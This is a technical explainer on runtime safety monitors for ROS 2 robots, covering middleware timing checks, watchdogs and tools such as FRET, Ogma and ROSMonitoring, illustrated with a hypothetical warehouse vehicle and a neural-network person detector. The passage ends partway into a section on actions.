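# Safety monitors on ROS 2: whether a message-passing standard can enforce runtime checks on robots and their AI components

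## ROS 2, its message standards and the idea of a safety monitor

ROS 2, the second generation of the Robot Operating System, is open-source middleware for robots. Middleware carries messages between programs, so that people can write each program without knowing how the others work. Despite its name, ROS 2 runs on top of an operating system, usually Linux, and supplies the libraries and tools through which a camera driver, a route planner and a motor controller exchange data. The first ROS came out in 2007. After about ten years it had architectural limits that were hard to remove without a full redesign, as Casini, Chen and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2*. ROS 2 followed in 2017, with support for time-critical computing among its main aims.

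The parts of a ROS 2 robot work together by exchanging messages, so an extra program can receive the same messages and check them against a written rule. Such a program is called a runtime monitor, and its rule might be "no faster than 0.3 m/s when a person is within two metres". Monitors are appealing for learned modules, the components whose behaviour comes from training, such as a neural-network detector, because people can read the messages a network sends even though they cannot read its weights like ordinary code. The harder question is whether a monitor can enforce its rule on the robot or only report violations.

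An imaginary warehouse vehicle drives at 1.5 m/s and brakes at 1.5 m/s². A neural network trained to find people in camera images outputs a list of detections at 10 Hz. A planner uses that list to send velocity commands to the wheels at 20 Hz. From full speed, the vehicle takes v/a = 1 second to stop and covers v²/2a = 0.75 metres.

### Nodes, topics, services and actions

On this vehicle, the camera driver, the detector, the planner and the wheel controller would each be a node, the program unit that sends and receives messages in ROS 2. Nodes can share one process or run on different machines. According to the ROS 2 documentation's *Nodes* page, they connect through distributed discovery, and each node should ideally do "one logical thing". The network of nodes and their connections is called the ROS graph.

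Most data moves over topics, which are named streams. The detector publishes its list under some name, and any node that subscribes to that name gets a copy. The ROS 2 documentation's *Topics* page describes two properties that are important for monitoring. A topic can have any number of publishers and subscribers, and they can come and go while the robot runs. The exchange is also anonymous, so a subscriber does not generally know which node sent a message, though it can find out.

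Each ROS 2 message has a type that defines its fields. If the definition lists a whole number and a text string, the ROS 2 code ensures that the fields always hold a whole number and a string, but it doesn't check what the number means. For example, the definition of the message for inertial sensors specifies angular velocities in radians per second, but according to the same page, no automated mechanism ensures that a sender uses that unit. Velocity commands have the same gap. In *Understanding actions*, a tutorial in the ROS 2 documentation, a keyboard program steers a simulated turtle with Twist messages on a topic called cmd_vel. Each message holds three linear and three angular velocities. The type rules out text in those fields, but it allows a command of 150 m/s as well as one of 1.5 m/s.

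ROS 2 has two other forms of exchange for jobs that a stream suits badly. A service is a request with a reply. According to the *Services* page of the ROS 2 documentation, it should return quickly because the client is usually waiting. Each service name should have only one server; if two nodes offer the same service, it is undefined which one gets the request. An action is for long-running goals such as "drive to shelf 14". The client sends the goal, the server returns a stream of feedback and then a result, and either side can end the job early.

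A node does its work in callbacks, which are functions that run when a message arrives or a timer fires. On the warehouse vehicle, each new image triggers the detector's callback, which runs the neural network and publishes a list of detections. A callback in the planner stores that list. Every 50 milliseconds, a timer triggers a second planner callback, which computes a velocity from the latest stored list and publishes it. The wheel controller's callback then turns the velocity into motor currents. The planner does not have to wait for a new list before it computes a velocity, so it sends roughly two commands for every list it receives.

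### The layers underneath

ROS 2 puts several layers of software between application code and the network. A programmer writes a node against a client library, usually rclcpp for C++ or rclpy for Python. These libraries are built on a common library, rcl, which implements the ROS concepts once for all languages. rcl uses the ROS middleware interface, rmw, which the ROS 2 documentation's *Internal ROS 2 interfaces* page describes as the minimum that the client libraries need from any middleware. A separate package translates rmw calls into those of a particular transport, which finds the other nodes, turns messages into bytes and sends them. rcl deliberately leaves the choice of which waiting callback runs next to the executor, a part of the client library, and this choice strongly affects timing.

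A monitor written against a client library is an ordinary node, and its author can in principle change the transport without rewriting it. The author can also choose between two ways to read messages. Normally, ROS 2 generates code for each message type in advance. Alternatively, generic code can read any message using a supplied description of its type, which gives the names and types of its fields. The second method is normally slower, according to the ROS 2 documentation, but it suits a general-purpose monitor because its supplier cannot know in advance every message type that customers will define.

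Most robots running ROS 2 send messages through an implementation of the Data Distribution Service (DDS), a publish-subscribe standard that has been used in aerospace and other mission-critical systems. Several companies sell or give away implementations. The default in the current release is Fast DDS, from the Spanish company eProsima. The ROS 2 documentation's *Lyrical Luth* page lists three alternatives with the same top tier of support: Cyclone DDS, RTI Connext and Zenoh.

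Unlike the other options, which implement DDS, Zenoh is a separate protocol. The ROS 2 core team chose it as the alternative after a summer of research and consultation, described in Open Robotics' *ROS 2 Alternative middleware report* (2023). By then the team had gathered eight years of complaints about DDS. DDS connects every participant with every other, which limits how large a system can grow. By default it also discovers participants through multicast, a way of addressing many machines at once. Many networks block or restrict multicast, and discovery then fails silently. A monitor that never discovers the planner receives no commands, and it cannot distinguish this from a planner with nothing to send. Zenoh needs a router program, running on the robot or reachable over the network, for nodes to discover each other, according to the ROS 2 documentation's *ROS 2 middleware implementations*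 page.

### Who maintains ROS 2, and who uses it

Since 2024 the Open Source Robotics Alliance has governed the project. Its Technical Governance Committee, which includes paying members and people chosen on merit, oversees several robotics projects. A ROS Project Management Committee runs ROS 2 from day to day, reviewing the code and deciding the technical direction. The ROS 2 documentation's *Project Governance* page listed sixteen members of this second committee in mid-2026. Seven worked at Intrinsic, a robotics software company, and one at eProsima, which makes the default transport.

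The current release, Lyrical Luth, is the twelfth and came out on May 22, 2026. In *ROS 2 Lyrical Luth Released!*, Open Robotics promises support until May 2031. The next release is due in May 2027.

Use of ROS has grown fast, with about 984 million package downloads in 2025, 85% more than in 2024, according to Open Robotics' *2025 ROS Metrics Report*. By October, ROS 2 accounted for 91.2% of downloads and the original ROS for the rest, and Open Robotics had 1,579 companies on its private list of users. These figures don't measure how many robots run ROS. A build server that reinstalls ROS every night adds to the downloads, outsiders cannot check the company list, and a server move wiped out most of the data for July. Open Robotics calls the figures ballpark estimates. Autoware, which Casini and colleagues describe as the largest open-source framework for autonomous driving, runs on ROS 2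 and is a better-documented example of serious use.

Nearly half of all downloads in 2025 were of Humble, a ROS 2 release from 2022, and another quarter were of Jazzy, from 2024. A monitor that requires a newer release will not work on many robots now in service.

### What is standard and what is habit

ROS 2 has no single standard. Its formal standards are in the DDS layer, at the bottom of the stack, and come from the Object Management Group (OMG), an industry consortium. OMG's *Data Distribution Service* catalogue lists fourteen specifications, with the core one at version 1.4, from March 2015. The most important companion is the wire protocol, RTPS, which defines what implementations send to each other over the network. Contributors to version 2.5, OMG's *DDS Interoperability Wire Protocol* (2022), include RTI, eProsima, MITRE and the US Naval Surface Warfare Center. Nodes on different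 DDS products can often communicate, but the ROS 2 documentation's *Different ROS 2 middleware vendors* page does not guarantee this and recommends using the same ROS version and the same transport throughout a system. A robot that uses Zenoh instead of DDS does not use the OMG layer at all.

These specifications govern how messages travel. The ROS community defines the format of messages, such as velocity commands and laser scans, in shared packages. The ROS Project Management Committee maintains the main collection, common_interfaces, together with the rest of the code. So many programs depend on these definitions that they work much like a standard, but no standards body has voted on them, and any company may define its own message types.

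Above that there is only common practice. Many mobile robots take their velocity commands on a topic named cmd_vel, but manufacturers do not have to use that name, separate the detector from the planner, or send the final motor commands over ROS 2 at all. A monitor subscribed to cmd_vel would receive nothing on a robot whose maker uses another name for the topic, even if the transport worked perfectly and every message had a familiar type.

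### Two kinds of monitor

An observing monitor receives copies of messages and can only report a violation or request a stop. ROS 2 makes this kind easy to build. Its standard recording tool, ros2 bag record, already subscribes to whatever topics the user names and writes the messages to disk without interrupting other nodes. A monitor can subscribe in the same way and check the messages against a rule instead of saving them. Actions are a little harder to observe. The standard tool for displaying the goals and results that pass between client and server needs a feature called introspection, which developers must switch on in the code of both. According to the ROS 2 documentation, the tool is available only in Kilted Kaiju, the 2025 release, and later releases.

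An observing monitor receives a bad command at about the same time as the wheel controller does, so the vehicle may already have started to execute it by the time the monitor requests a stop.

An intercepting monitor sits in the message path. On the warehouse vehicle, the planner would publish to a private topic, the monitor would subscribe to it, and only the monitor would publish to the topic that the wheel controller obeys. The monitor can then let a command through, hold it back, reduce its speed from 1.5 m/s to 0.3 m/s, or replace it with a stop command. The drawback is that every command, even a harmless one, takes this longer route.

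The two kinds of monitor also fail differently. If an observing monitor crashes, the robot keeps driving unmonitored, whereas if an intercepting monitor crashes, commands stop reaching the wheel controller. The controller should then bring the vehicle to its safe state, a condition in which it does no harm. For a vehicle on a level warehouse floor, that means standing still with the brakes on. If the controller holds the last velocity instead, the vehicle will keep moving without new commands to steer or stop it.

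A monitor that intercepts commands gives little protection if commands can bypass it. The designer needs what computer security calls complete mediation, which means that every command to the motors passes through the check. ROS 2 topics do not provide this by themselves. Any number of nodes may publish to cmd_vel, and the wheel controller does not normally check which node sent a given message. A joystick program left running after a test could therefore drive the vehicle without its commands passing through the monitor.

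### Three conditions for enforcement

A monitor can enforce a rule only if it receives every relevant command, can determine from the messages it receives whether a command breaks the rule, and acts before harm occurs. It can meet any one of these conditions and fail the others.

Complete mediation corresponds to the condition on reach, and it depends mostly on how the particular robot is wired and configured. The condition on judgement depends more on the rule. A few lines of code can check "Never exceed 1.5 m/s" from the command alone. Checking "Slow down near people" also requires knowing where the people are, and on the warehouse vehicle that information comes from the learned detector. If the detector misses someone standing behind a pallet, it publishes an empty list and the planner commands full speed. The two messages are consistent with each other and with the rule, so a monitor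 that reads only these topics cannot detect the error without a second source, such as a laser scanner.

The vehicle's camera and planner rates use up part of the margin even without a monitor. A person who steps out just after the camera has taken an image may not appear in the next one for up to 100 milliseconds, and the planner may need another 50 to reach its next command. At 1.5 m/s the vehicle travels 22.5 centimetres in those 150 milliseconds, even if computation takes no time. With the 75 centimetres of braking, it needs nearly a metre to stop. Each further 100 milliseconds of delay, whether in the neural network, a queue or the monitor, adds 15 centimetres.

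## What the middleware checks by itself

If the detector on the warehouse vehicle crashes, its lists of people stop arriving, and ROS 2 can report the gap without any added monitor. The middleware and packages built for it provide several such checks, covering the form and timing of messages and the state of the nodes that send them. Most only raise an event or publish a status message, so the robot's developers have to write the code that responds.

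### Message types and delivery settings

Some checks happen before any message is sent. A publisher and a subscriber must use the same message type, and ROS 2 releases since Iron (2023) identify each type by a hash computed from the message definition. If one company adds a field to its detection message and another does not, the two versions have different hashes even though they share a name. Nodes exchange the hashes during discovery, and a developer can display them with a standard command, as Foxglove's *Sending ROS 2 Message Types Over the Wire* shows.

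On Zenoh, the hash is part of the key under which a node sends its data, so a subscriber with a different hash receives nothing. The widely used Humble release has a constant placeholder instead of real hashes, according to ZettaScale Labs' *distro compatibility*. Stereolabs' *Using Zenoh as ROS 2 Middleware* warns that a Humble node and a Jazzy node therefore discover each other but silently fail to communicate, which is a problem for anyone who sells a monitor for other companies' robots.

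A matching hash shows that two nodes share a definition, but neither the hash nor the type ensures that they use the same units.

The delivery settings, which ROS 2 calls quality of service (QoS), must also be compatible. Each publisher and each subscription has its own settings, such as whether to resend lost messages, how many messages to queue and how long the gap between two messages may be. The publisher offers a level of service and the subscription requests a minimum. According to the ROS 2 documentation's *Quality of Service settings*, the two connect only if the offer is at least as strict as the request on every setting that affects compatibility.

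Suppose the detector uses ROS 2's sensor data profile, which sends messages on a "best effort" basis and favours recent readings over delivering every reading. The monitor's developer requests "reliable" delivery to avoid missing messages. That request is stricter than what the detector offers, so the monitor receives none of the detector's lists. ROS 2 can notify both nodes of the incompatibility if their developers have supplied callbacks for that event.

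The same rule affects a monitor that checks timing. By default, a publisher sets no maximum gap between messages. If the detector uses that default, a monitor that requests a maximum gap of 150 milliseconds will not connect to it, again because the request is stricter than what the detector offers. The monitor's supplier therefore cannot add this check unless someone changes the detector's publisher to offer a maximum gap of 150 milliseconds or less.

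Such mistakes are easy to make because DDS has more than 20 QoS policies. Lee, Kang and Park (2025) analysed 16 of them in *Dependency Chain Analysis of ROS 2 DDS QoS Policies* and found that users lack clear guidance on which combinations are safe. Users then tune by trial and error, and robots fail unexpectedly at run time. Zenoh largely removes this problem, along with the compatibility check. According to rmw_zenoh_cpp's *Design* document, essentially no QoS settings are incompatible, so any publisher can match any subscriber. A monitor that works on Zenoh may therefore fail to connect when a customer runs the same code on Fast DDS.

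### Deadline, liveliness and lifespan

Three QoS settings govern timing once two nodes have connected. *ROS QoS* (Burek, 2019) sets out the design that brought them from DDS into ROS 2. All three are off by default.

A deadline is the longest gap allowed between consecutive messages on a topic. If the detector takes longer than that to publish, the middleware can raise an event at both the detector and the planner that receives its messages.

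A message meets the deadline if it reaches rmw, the interface between ROS 2 and the transport, in time, even if it then waits because the planner is busy with another callback. Burek describes this as a simplification that leaves out the overhead of ROS itself. Events also wait, because the executor passes them on when it next checks for work, and it may combine several events of the same type into one. A planner stuck in a long callback therefore gets neither the list nor the warning until the callback ends.

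Liveliness concerns the publisher itself. The publisher holds a lease, and if nothing renews it in time, the middleware considers the publisher dead and raises an event. Under the automatic setting, which is the ROS default, the middleware renews the lease itself. The DDS text that Burek reproduces recommends this setting for applications that only need to detect the failure of a whole process. If the neural network hangs while waiting for the graphics processor, its process is still running, so the middleware keeps renewing the lease and raises no event.

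A manual setting requires the node to publish a message or call a function to renew its lease. This detects the hang as long as the call is in the code that can hang. If a developer puts it in a separate thread for convenience, that thread will keep renewing the lease for a detector that has stopped working.

The current ROS 2 documentation describes automatic liveliness a little differently from the DDS text, as a lease that lasts until some time after any of the node's publishers last sent a message. A running but silent node would eventually count as dead under this description but not under the DDS text. A developer who relies on the setting should test that case on the transport the robot uses.

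Lifespan limits the age of a message. With a lifespan of 100 milliseconds on velocity commands, a command that spent 300 milliseconds on a congested wireless link would never reach the wheel controller. Unlike the deadline and liveliness settings, lifespan can stop a message, but it does so silently, and the documentation lists no event for it. DDS normally stamps a message when the publisher sends it and calculates the expiry time from that stamp, so the clocks of the sending and receiving machines must roughly agree. If DDS detects that they do not, it may count from the message's arrival instead, which ignores any network delay.

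A message can be much newer than the data in it. If the detector is working through a backlog of images, it may publish a list that describes the aisle as it was half a second ago. DDS stamps that list with the time of sending and treats it as new. To find the age of the data, a monitor needs the time the camera took the image, which the detector has to include in its message.

Support for these settings also varies by transport and by date. The rmw_zenoh_cpp design document, with notes dated February 2024, lists deadline and lifespan as unimplemented. The transport's developers also named the missing deadline and liveliness events as a known limitation in the ROSCon talk *RMW Zenoh An alternative middleware for ROS 2*. According to the changelogs in ROS Index's *rmw_zenoh_cpp*, these events were added for Lyrical in April 2026 and for Humble, Jazzy and Kilted in July 2026. The entries do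 not mention lifespan. A robot with an older version of the transport will get no deadline event, however long the detector stays silent.

### A 150-millisecond deadline on the warehouse vehicle

The detector publishes a list every 100 milliseconds. A deadline of exactly 100 milliseconds would raise an event whenever a list came slightly late, so the developers set the deadline to 150 milliseconds on both the detector's publisher and the planner's subscription.

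The detector then hangs just after sending a list, while the vehicle is driving at 1.5 m/s. By the time the deadline passes, the vehicle has travelled 0.225 metres. The missed deadline triggers a callback in the planner, which sets the target speed to zero. The planner's timer may take up to 50 milliseconds more to send that command, which adds 0.075 metres. Braking takes another 0.75 metres, so the vehicle stops about 1.05 metres from where it was when the last list arrived, not counting computation or network delays.

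All of this depends on the callback, because the documentation leaves developers to handle QoS events "in a way they see fit". The planner in this example uses whatever list it last stored, so without a callback it would keep computing velocities from the old list 20 times a second. The wheel controller would still receive well-formed commands regularly, so a deadline on the velocity topic would raise no event either.

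The planner can fail too, and its callback would fail with it. The wheel controller therefore needs its own deadline on the velocity topic and its own code to apply the brakes. Commands normally arrive every 50 milliseconds. If the controller's deadline is 75 milliseconds, the vehicle travels about 11 centimetres before the missed-deadline event.

A deadline and automatic liveliness respond differently to different faults in the detector:

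| Fault in the detector | 150 ms deadline | Automatic liveliness |
|---|---|---|
| The process crashes | Event 150 ms after the last list | Event when the lease runs out |
| The network hangs but the process keeps running | Event 150 ms after the last list | No event |
| Lists arrive every 100 ms but describe images half a second old | No event | No event |
| Lists arrive every 100 ms but leave out a person | No event | No event |

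An empty list passes all of these checks if it has the right type and hash and arrives from a live publisher within its deadline. It passes even when someone is standing in the aisle, because none of the checks uses information about the aisle.

### Node states, diagnostics and watchdogs

Other checks concern the nodes. A managed (or lifecycle) node has four main states: unconfigured, inactive, active and finalized. Biggs and Foote (2015) designed these states in *Managed nodes* so that a supervising program could make sure every part of a robot had started correctly before any part began to act. On the warehouse vehicle, the supervisor could keep the planner inactive until the detector had loaded its neural network. According to *Managing node lifecycles* in the ROS 2 documentation, hardware drivers are a common use because cameras and motors often have to start and stop in a set order.

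The supervisor uses the standard messages and services listed on the ROS 2 documentation's *lifecycle_msgs* page to query a node's current state, request a change of state and receive a timestamped notice of each transition. If an active node encounters an error it cannot handle, such as an uncaught exception, it moves into error processing. It returns to the unconfigured state if cleanup succeeds, and otherwise ends in the finalized state.

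Apart from these states, Biggs and Foote treat the node as a black box. If a detector runs out of memory and throws an exception, it will leave the active state and the supervisor will be notified, but a detector that runs normally and fails to detect a person will stay active. The supervisor also handles recovery in this design. It might deactivate the planner, for instance, which would end the stream of velocity commands. The vehicle would then stop only if the wheel controller brakes when commands cease.

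Nodes can also publish diagnostic messages, which give the status of some part of the robot. A program called the diagnostic aggregator combines them into an overall report. The ROS 2 documentation's *rosgraph_monitor* page describes a package that applies this system to the ROS graph. It reports an error if a node disappears, and a warning if a publisher has no subscriber or a subscriber has no publisher. It can also check whether topics run at their expected rate.

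For the rate check, developers must turn on a separate collection of topic statistics and set a deadline on the publisher. The graph monitor derives the expected rate from that deadline. Subscriptions need no deadline, so this check cannot break a connection as a monitor's own deadline request can. But it only produces diagnostic messages. If the detector disappears, an operator may see an error on a screen, but the vehicle will keep driving unless another program reads the diagnostics and tells it to stop.

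Software watchdogs come closer to triggering a reaction. A watchdog monitors a regular signal, the heartbeat, and reports a failure if it is late. The ROS 2 Safety-Critical Working Group maintains a library of watchdogs that combines QoS policies with managed nodes. In a later version, *SW Watchdog*, the example heartbeat comes every 200 milliseconds and the watchdog allows up to 220, during which the warehouse vehicle travels 33 centimetres. If no heartbeat arrives in that time, the watchdog goes from active to inactive, and a supervisor can respond to that transition by stopping the robot.

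Developers can add the library's heartbeat node to an existing process without rewriting the nodes already in it. But the heartbeat then mainly shows that the process is running, and it may continue while a neural network in the same process hangs. The later version of the library uses ordinary timers instead of QoS events so that it can run on Zenoh. Because the watchdog then does its own timing, it also doesn't need to request a deadline that the publisher might not offer.

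Independent developers have built further layers on top, such as the open-source project ros2_medkit, which adds a central fault manager that collects fault reports from the whole robot and determines when a fault is real. The ROS 2 documentation's *ros2_medkit_fault_manager* page describes a counter that falls with each report of failure and rises with each report that all is well. With a threshold of minus three, the manager confirms a fault after three failures in a row. One late message then does not stop the robot, but a real fault takes longer to confirm. If reports come 150 milliseconds apart, the third arrives after 450 milliseconds, when the vehicle has gone 68 centimetres.

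The manager can also preserve evidence. *Why we did not extend /diagnostics?*, a post about the project, describes a fault database that survives a restart and a recording that by default runs from five seconds before a confirmed fault to one second after it.

Another part of the project looks for faults that neither stop a node nor appear in the error log, such as a QoS mismatch or a misspelt topic name. ROS Index's *ros2_medkit_graph_watchdog* dates the tool's first release to August 2026. By default, the tool checks once a second and reports a node as dead after three missed checks. At full speed, the vehicle travels at least 3 metres between the first and third missed checks, so the tool is better suited to maintenance than to preventing a collision.

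### What car-software architects found missing

The car industry has built more of this supervision into the platform itself. AUTOSAR, a consortium of carmakers and their suppliers, publishes a middleware standard called the Adaptive Platform. *A Comparison of ROS 2 and AUTOSAR Adaptive Platform* (Hegerath, Klüner et al., April 2026) evaluates both against 33 requirements drawn up from interviews with nine software architects at ZF Group, a large automotive supplier. ROS 2 met 13 requirements and failed 19, while AUTOSAR Adaptive met 23 and failed nine, and each met one more in part.

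ROS 2 did better on scheduling, meeting five of nine requirements to AUTOSAR's two, but most of its weaknesses were in areas that matter to a safety monitor. One requirement was that developers could state a data field's units and allowed range so that the platform could validate the data. ROS 2 has no such feature, so it passes on a command of 150 m/s just as it would one of 1.5 m/s. AUTOSAR met this requirement only in part, because developers can state units in its configuration files but have to program the conversion themselves.

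The gap was widest on watchdogs, where AUTOSAR met all four requirements and ROS 2 met none. AUTOSAR's health-management component can check that a function runs at the expected rate, that it gets from one marked point in the code to another within a set time, and that it passes those points in the right order. These checks track execution inside a program, whereas a ROS 2 deadline only measures the gaps between messages. If developers marked the points where the detector receives an image and where it publishes the resulting list, the AUTOSAR check could detect that the work had taken half a second, but a ROS 2 deadline would still be met as long as a list came out every 100 milliseconds.

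ROS 2 also lacks a central fault manager and a central mechanism for safety reactions. AUTOSAR's health and execution management can switch components to a fail-safe state in response to one fault or a combination of faults. On a ROS 2 robot, developers have to connect faults to safety reactions themselves, using event callbacks, supervisors and the wheel controller's own logic.

Two of the ratings look doubtful. Hegerath and colleagues credit ROS 2 with configurable timeouts on data from other components, but "only for Request-response communication", which means services. The QoS documentation describes deadlines for topics, with events for both publishers and subscriptions, and Burek's design left services and actions out of the first implementation. The entry seems to have the restriction backwards, although ROS 2 passes either way, so the total does not change.

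The other doubtful rating is for the requirement that components be able to report errors to a common fault manager. ROS 2 passes because developers can raise and log errors, but it fails the next entry because it has no central fault manager. A stricter reading of the first requirement would lower its score to 12.

The totals are rough for other reasons too. All nine architects worked for one company and knew AUTOSAR's older Classic platform well, which probably influenced what they asked for. ZF staff rated ROS 2 while researchers at RWTH Aachen University rated AUTOSAR, and both groups worked from specifications and documentation rather than running systems. Every requirement had equal weight, so a missing setting for stack size counted as much as a missing safety reaction.

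When ROS 2 fails a requirement, a robot builder may still be able to add the missing function. For example, ros2_medkit already offers a fault manager. Hegerath and colleagues note that application-level libraries can supply some of the missing functions, while others need deeper changes to the middleware or its links with the operating system. A range check on velocity commands needs only an ordinary node in the right place. Supervising the order in which callbacks run is harder, because the messages between nodes do not show that order.

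## How a written rule becomes a monitor that can block a message

Checking a fixed speed limit takes one comparison per message, and a developer can write that monitor by hand. Rules about people and time are harder to get right because whether a message breaks the rule depends on earlier messages. So researchers have built tools that generate a monitor's code from a written rule. Other tools place a monitor in the message path, where it can withhold or change a command.

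### From an English sentence to C code

*Monitoring ROS2* (Perez, Mavridou and colleagues, 2022) describes a NASA method that links three existing tools to turn a written rule into code. A developer enters the rule in FRET, the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool. Ogma turns FRET's output into a specification in Copilot, a language for describing monitors, and the Copilot compiler produces C code. Ogma also generates the ROS 2 node that wraps this code.

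FRET does not accept free English, which is too ambiguous to translate automatically. It accepts a restricted form with up to six fields: the scope in which the rule applies, the condition that triggers it, the component it binds, the word "shall", a time limit and the required response. For the warehouse vehicle, the rule about slowing down near people could look like this:

```
upon persisted(2, person_distance < 2.0) the vehicle shall
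within 10 ticks satisfy speed <= 0.3
```

Suppose one tick lasts 100 milliseconds, the time between two lists from the detector. The expression persisted(2, p) becomes true when p has held for the previous two ticks and still holds now, so the detector must report a nearby person in three lists in a row. A single false detection has no effect. Ten ticks give the vehicle one second to slow down, which is enough to brake from 1.5 to 0.3 m/s in 0.8 seconds.

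FRET translates the sentence into metric temporal logic, which adds operators about time to ordinary logic. The operator G means "at every step", and F[0,10] means "at some step between now and ten steps from now". If "near" stands for the moment the condition becomes true and "slow" for a speed of at most 0.3 m/s, the rule becomes:

```
G (near → F[0,10] slow)
```

A running monitor cannot look ten steps ahead, so FRET also produces a version that refers only to the past, and Ogma works from that one. Two further operators are needed here. O[10,10] means "exactly ten steps ago", and H[0,10] means "at every step from ten steps ago until now". The monitor reports a violation whenever this is true:

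```
O[10,10] near  and  H[0,10] not slow
```

In words, someone came near ten steps ago and the vehicle has been too fast ever since.

The formula makes a mistake in the rule easier to spot. A vehicle satisfies the rule even if it slows to 0.3 m/s for a single step and then speeds up again beside the person, because the condition triggers only when it becomes true. A developer who wants the vehicle to stay slow needs a different rule, such as one that limits the speed to 0.3 m/s at every step where someone has been within two metres for the last 1.2 seconds. FRET includes a simulator and written explanations of each formula to help people catch such errors.

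Copilot compiles the formula into a C function named step(). The node around it subscribes to the topics that carry the distance and the speed. When a message arrives, the node stores the new value and calls step(), which re-evaluates the rule and calls a handler function if the vehicle has broken it. Each call finishes in a predictable time. The developer has to supply a file that links each variable in the rule to a topic and a message type, since FRET contains no information about ROS.

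In the 2022 tools, the `persisted` operator measures time by counting steps, and the node takes a step whenever any input arrives. If the vehicle publishes distances 10 times a second and speeds 20 times a second, `step()` runs 30 times a second. Ten steps then last a third of a second instead of a full second, and the monitor reports a violation while the vehicle is still braking correctly. If both inputs stop, nothing calls `step()` and the monitor reports nothing, so the vehicle still needs a deadline on those topics. Perez and colleagues listed evaluation on a fixed clock as future work.

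This chain produces an observing monitor. The node has a separate topic for each rule and publishes an empty message there when the vehicle breaks that rule. A second generated node writes these violations to the ROS log. In the forum thread *NASA's Ogma > Introducing preliminary ROS support*, users suggested sending violations to the standard diagnostics topic instead, and Ogma's developer offered to make the destination configurable. Either way, another program has to read the message and stop the vehicle. The same is true of several other monitoring languages with ROS connections, such as RTLola, when their monitors only receive copies of messages.

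### Placing the monitor in the message path

*ROSRV* (Huang, Erdogan and colleagues, 2014) describes an early tool for blocking messages, which relied on a central program in the original ROS called the Master. Publishers register their addresses with the Master, and subscribers look them up there. The tool put its own program, RVMaster, in front of the Master and hid the Master behind a firewall. When a subscriber requested a publisher's address, RVMaster returned the address of a monitor instead. Messages then passed through the monitor without any change to the nodes' code.

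The test robot was the LandShark, an unmanned ground vehicle with a paintball gun that could shoot the vehicle itself. The monitor read the gun's tilt from the joint positions and set a variable to "safe" when the tilt was above −0.45. If a trigger message arrived while the variable was "unsafe", the monitor dropped it. The variable started as "unsafe", so the gun could not fire before the first position reading. But its value never expired, so if the position messages stopped after a safe reading, the monitor would keep allowing shots while the gun turned.

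ROSRV monitors could also change a message, for instance to reduce an acceleration that would tip the vehicle over. In a system with a little over ten nodes, monitoring delayed each message by a few milliseconds. All monitors ran in one process, and Huang and colleagues expected trouble with larger systems.

ROS 2 nodes discover each other without a Master, so this method does not carry over. Ferrando, Cardoso and colleagues (2020), in *ROSMonitoring*, found a more portable one, which only requires that a topic can be renamed when a node starts. On the warehouse vehicle it would work as follows:

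1. A generator reads a configuration file and edits the planner's launch file, so that the planner publishes its commands on cmd_vel_mon instead of cmd_vel. The planner's code stays the same.
2. The generated monitor subscribes to cmd_vel_mon and receives each command.
3. It converts the command to JSON, a common text format, and sends it to a separate checking program, the oracle.
4. The oracle checks the command against the rule and returns a verdict.
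5. If the verdict is favourable, the monitor publishes the command on cmd_vel, where the wheel controller receives it as before. Otherwise it withholds the command, logs it and, if the developer has chosen this option, publishes a warning.

Because the oracle is separate, a developer can change the language the rules are written in without changing the ROS side. An oracle can also return an altered message for the monitor to publish. Developers can rename the topic at the receiving end too. Ferrando and colleagues did this for the wheel node in a simulation of the Mars rover Curiosity, because a person sent the driving commands from outside ROS. Their monitor discarded commands to turn faster than 10 or drive straight faster than 15, limits they had set by testing how fast the rover could go before it rolled over.

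In the published algorithm, the monitor forwards a message only after the oracle has replied, so commands stop if the oracle crashes, just as they do if the monitor crashes. Even when every program works, withholding a command may not protect anyone. If the planner sends 1.5 m/s with a person nearby and the monitor withholds the command, the wheel controller keeps following the previous command, perhaps also 1.5 m/s, until its own 75-millisecond deadline passes. If the next command is harmless and arrives before then, the controller does not detect the gap. For velocities, replacing a bad command with a slower one is usually better than dropping it.

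Ferrando and colleagues measured the delay with ten nodes, each publishing on its own topic. At 100 messages a second per topic, the delay was under a millisecond. At 500, a single monitor for all ten topics made the run almost four times as long, and individual messages waited up to several seconds. With one monitor per topic, the overhead fell to about 9%. At 1,000 messages a second per topic, even ten monitors could not keep up. The bottleneck was the exchange with the oracle, which handles messages one at a time to preserve their order.

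The warehouse vehicle's 10 lists and 20 commands a second are far below these rates. But the measurements used the original ROS and a rule that was always true and took constant time to check. *Runtime Verification and Field-Based Testing for ROS-Based Robotic Systems* (Caldas, Piñera García and colleagues, 2024) also points out that the measurements treat the monitor as a black box, so they do not separate the overhead of gathering data from the overhead of judging it. Its guidelines advise teams to work out how much delay the robot can tolerate before they choose a monitor. For this vehicle, a team could express that delay as a distance, at 1.5 centimetres for every 10 milliseconds.

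### Services and the order of messages

The 2020 version handled only topics. *ROSMonitoring 2.0* (Saadat, Ferrando and colleagues, 2024) added services, which need one check on the request and another on the response. The monitor acts as the server to the client and as a client to the real server. It sends the request to the oracle and calls the server only if the verdict is favourable. When the server answers, the monitor has the oracle check the response before passing it on, though by then the server has already done the work. If either check fails, the client receives an error instead of waiting forever.

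Version 2.0 also addresses a problem with rules that refer to several topics. Messages on one topic normally arrive in the order the node published them, but messages on different topics can arrive out of order. Saadat and colleagues used a drone whose battery node reported a percentage and whose supervisor node turned it into a status of healthy, warning or critical. One of their rules, written in past-time logic, required every status to match an earlier percentage. The status often reached the monitor before the percentage it was based on, so the monitor reported false violations.

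Their remedy keeps a separate queue for each topic or service. The monitor waits until every queue contains at least one message, then sends the one with the earliest publication time to the oracle. This eliminated the wrong verdicts, but one empty queue delays all the others. In the experiment, the supervisor called a service to change the drone's warning lights only when the battery status changed. The second call came when the battery reached 40%, about 2.4 seconds into the run at the battery node's rate of 25 messages a second. Until then, messages piled up in the other queues.

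On the warehouse vehicle, the same method would make a velocity command wait up to 100 milliseconds for the next list of people, during which the vehicle could travel 15 centimetres. It could also lock up a robot if the planner computed a command only when it received a new list and the monitor filtered both topics in order. The list would stay in the monitor's queue until a command arrived, and the planner would send no command until it got the list. Saadat and colleagues warn against ordering two topics when one depends on the filtered output of the other. They ran their experiments on the original ROS, and at that time only the service checks were available in ROS 2.

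### Why dropping a message does not stop a goal

In ROS 2, a long-running job such as "drive to shelf 14" is an action. Each action has three services, for submitting a goal, requesting its result and canceling it, and two topics, for feedback on progress and the status of all current goals. A monitor that checks these five endpoints independently has no record of which messages belong to the same job.

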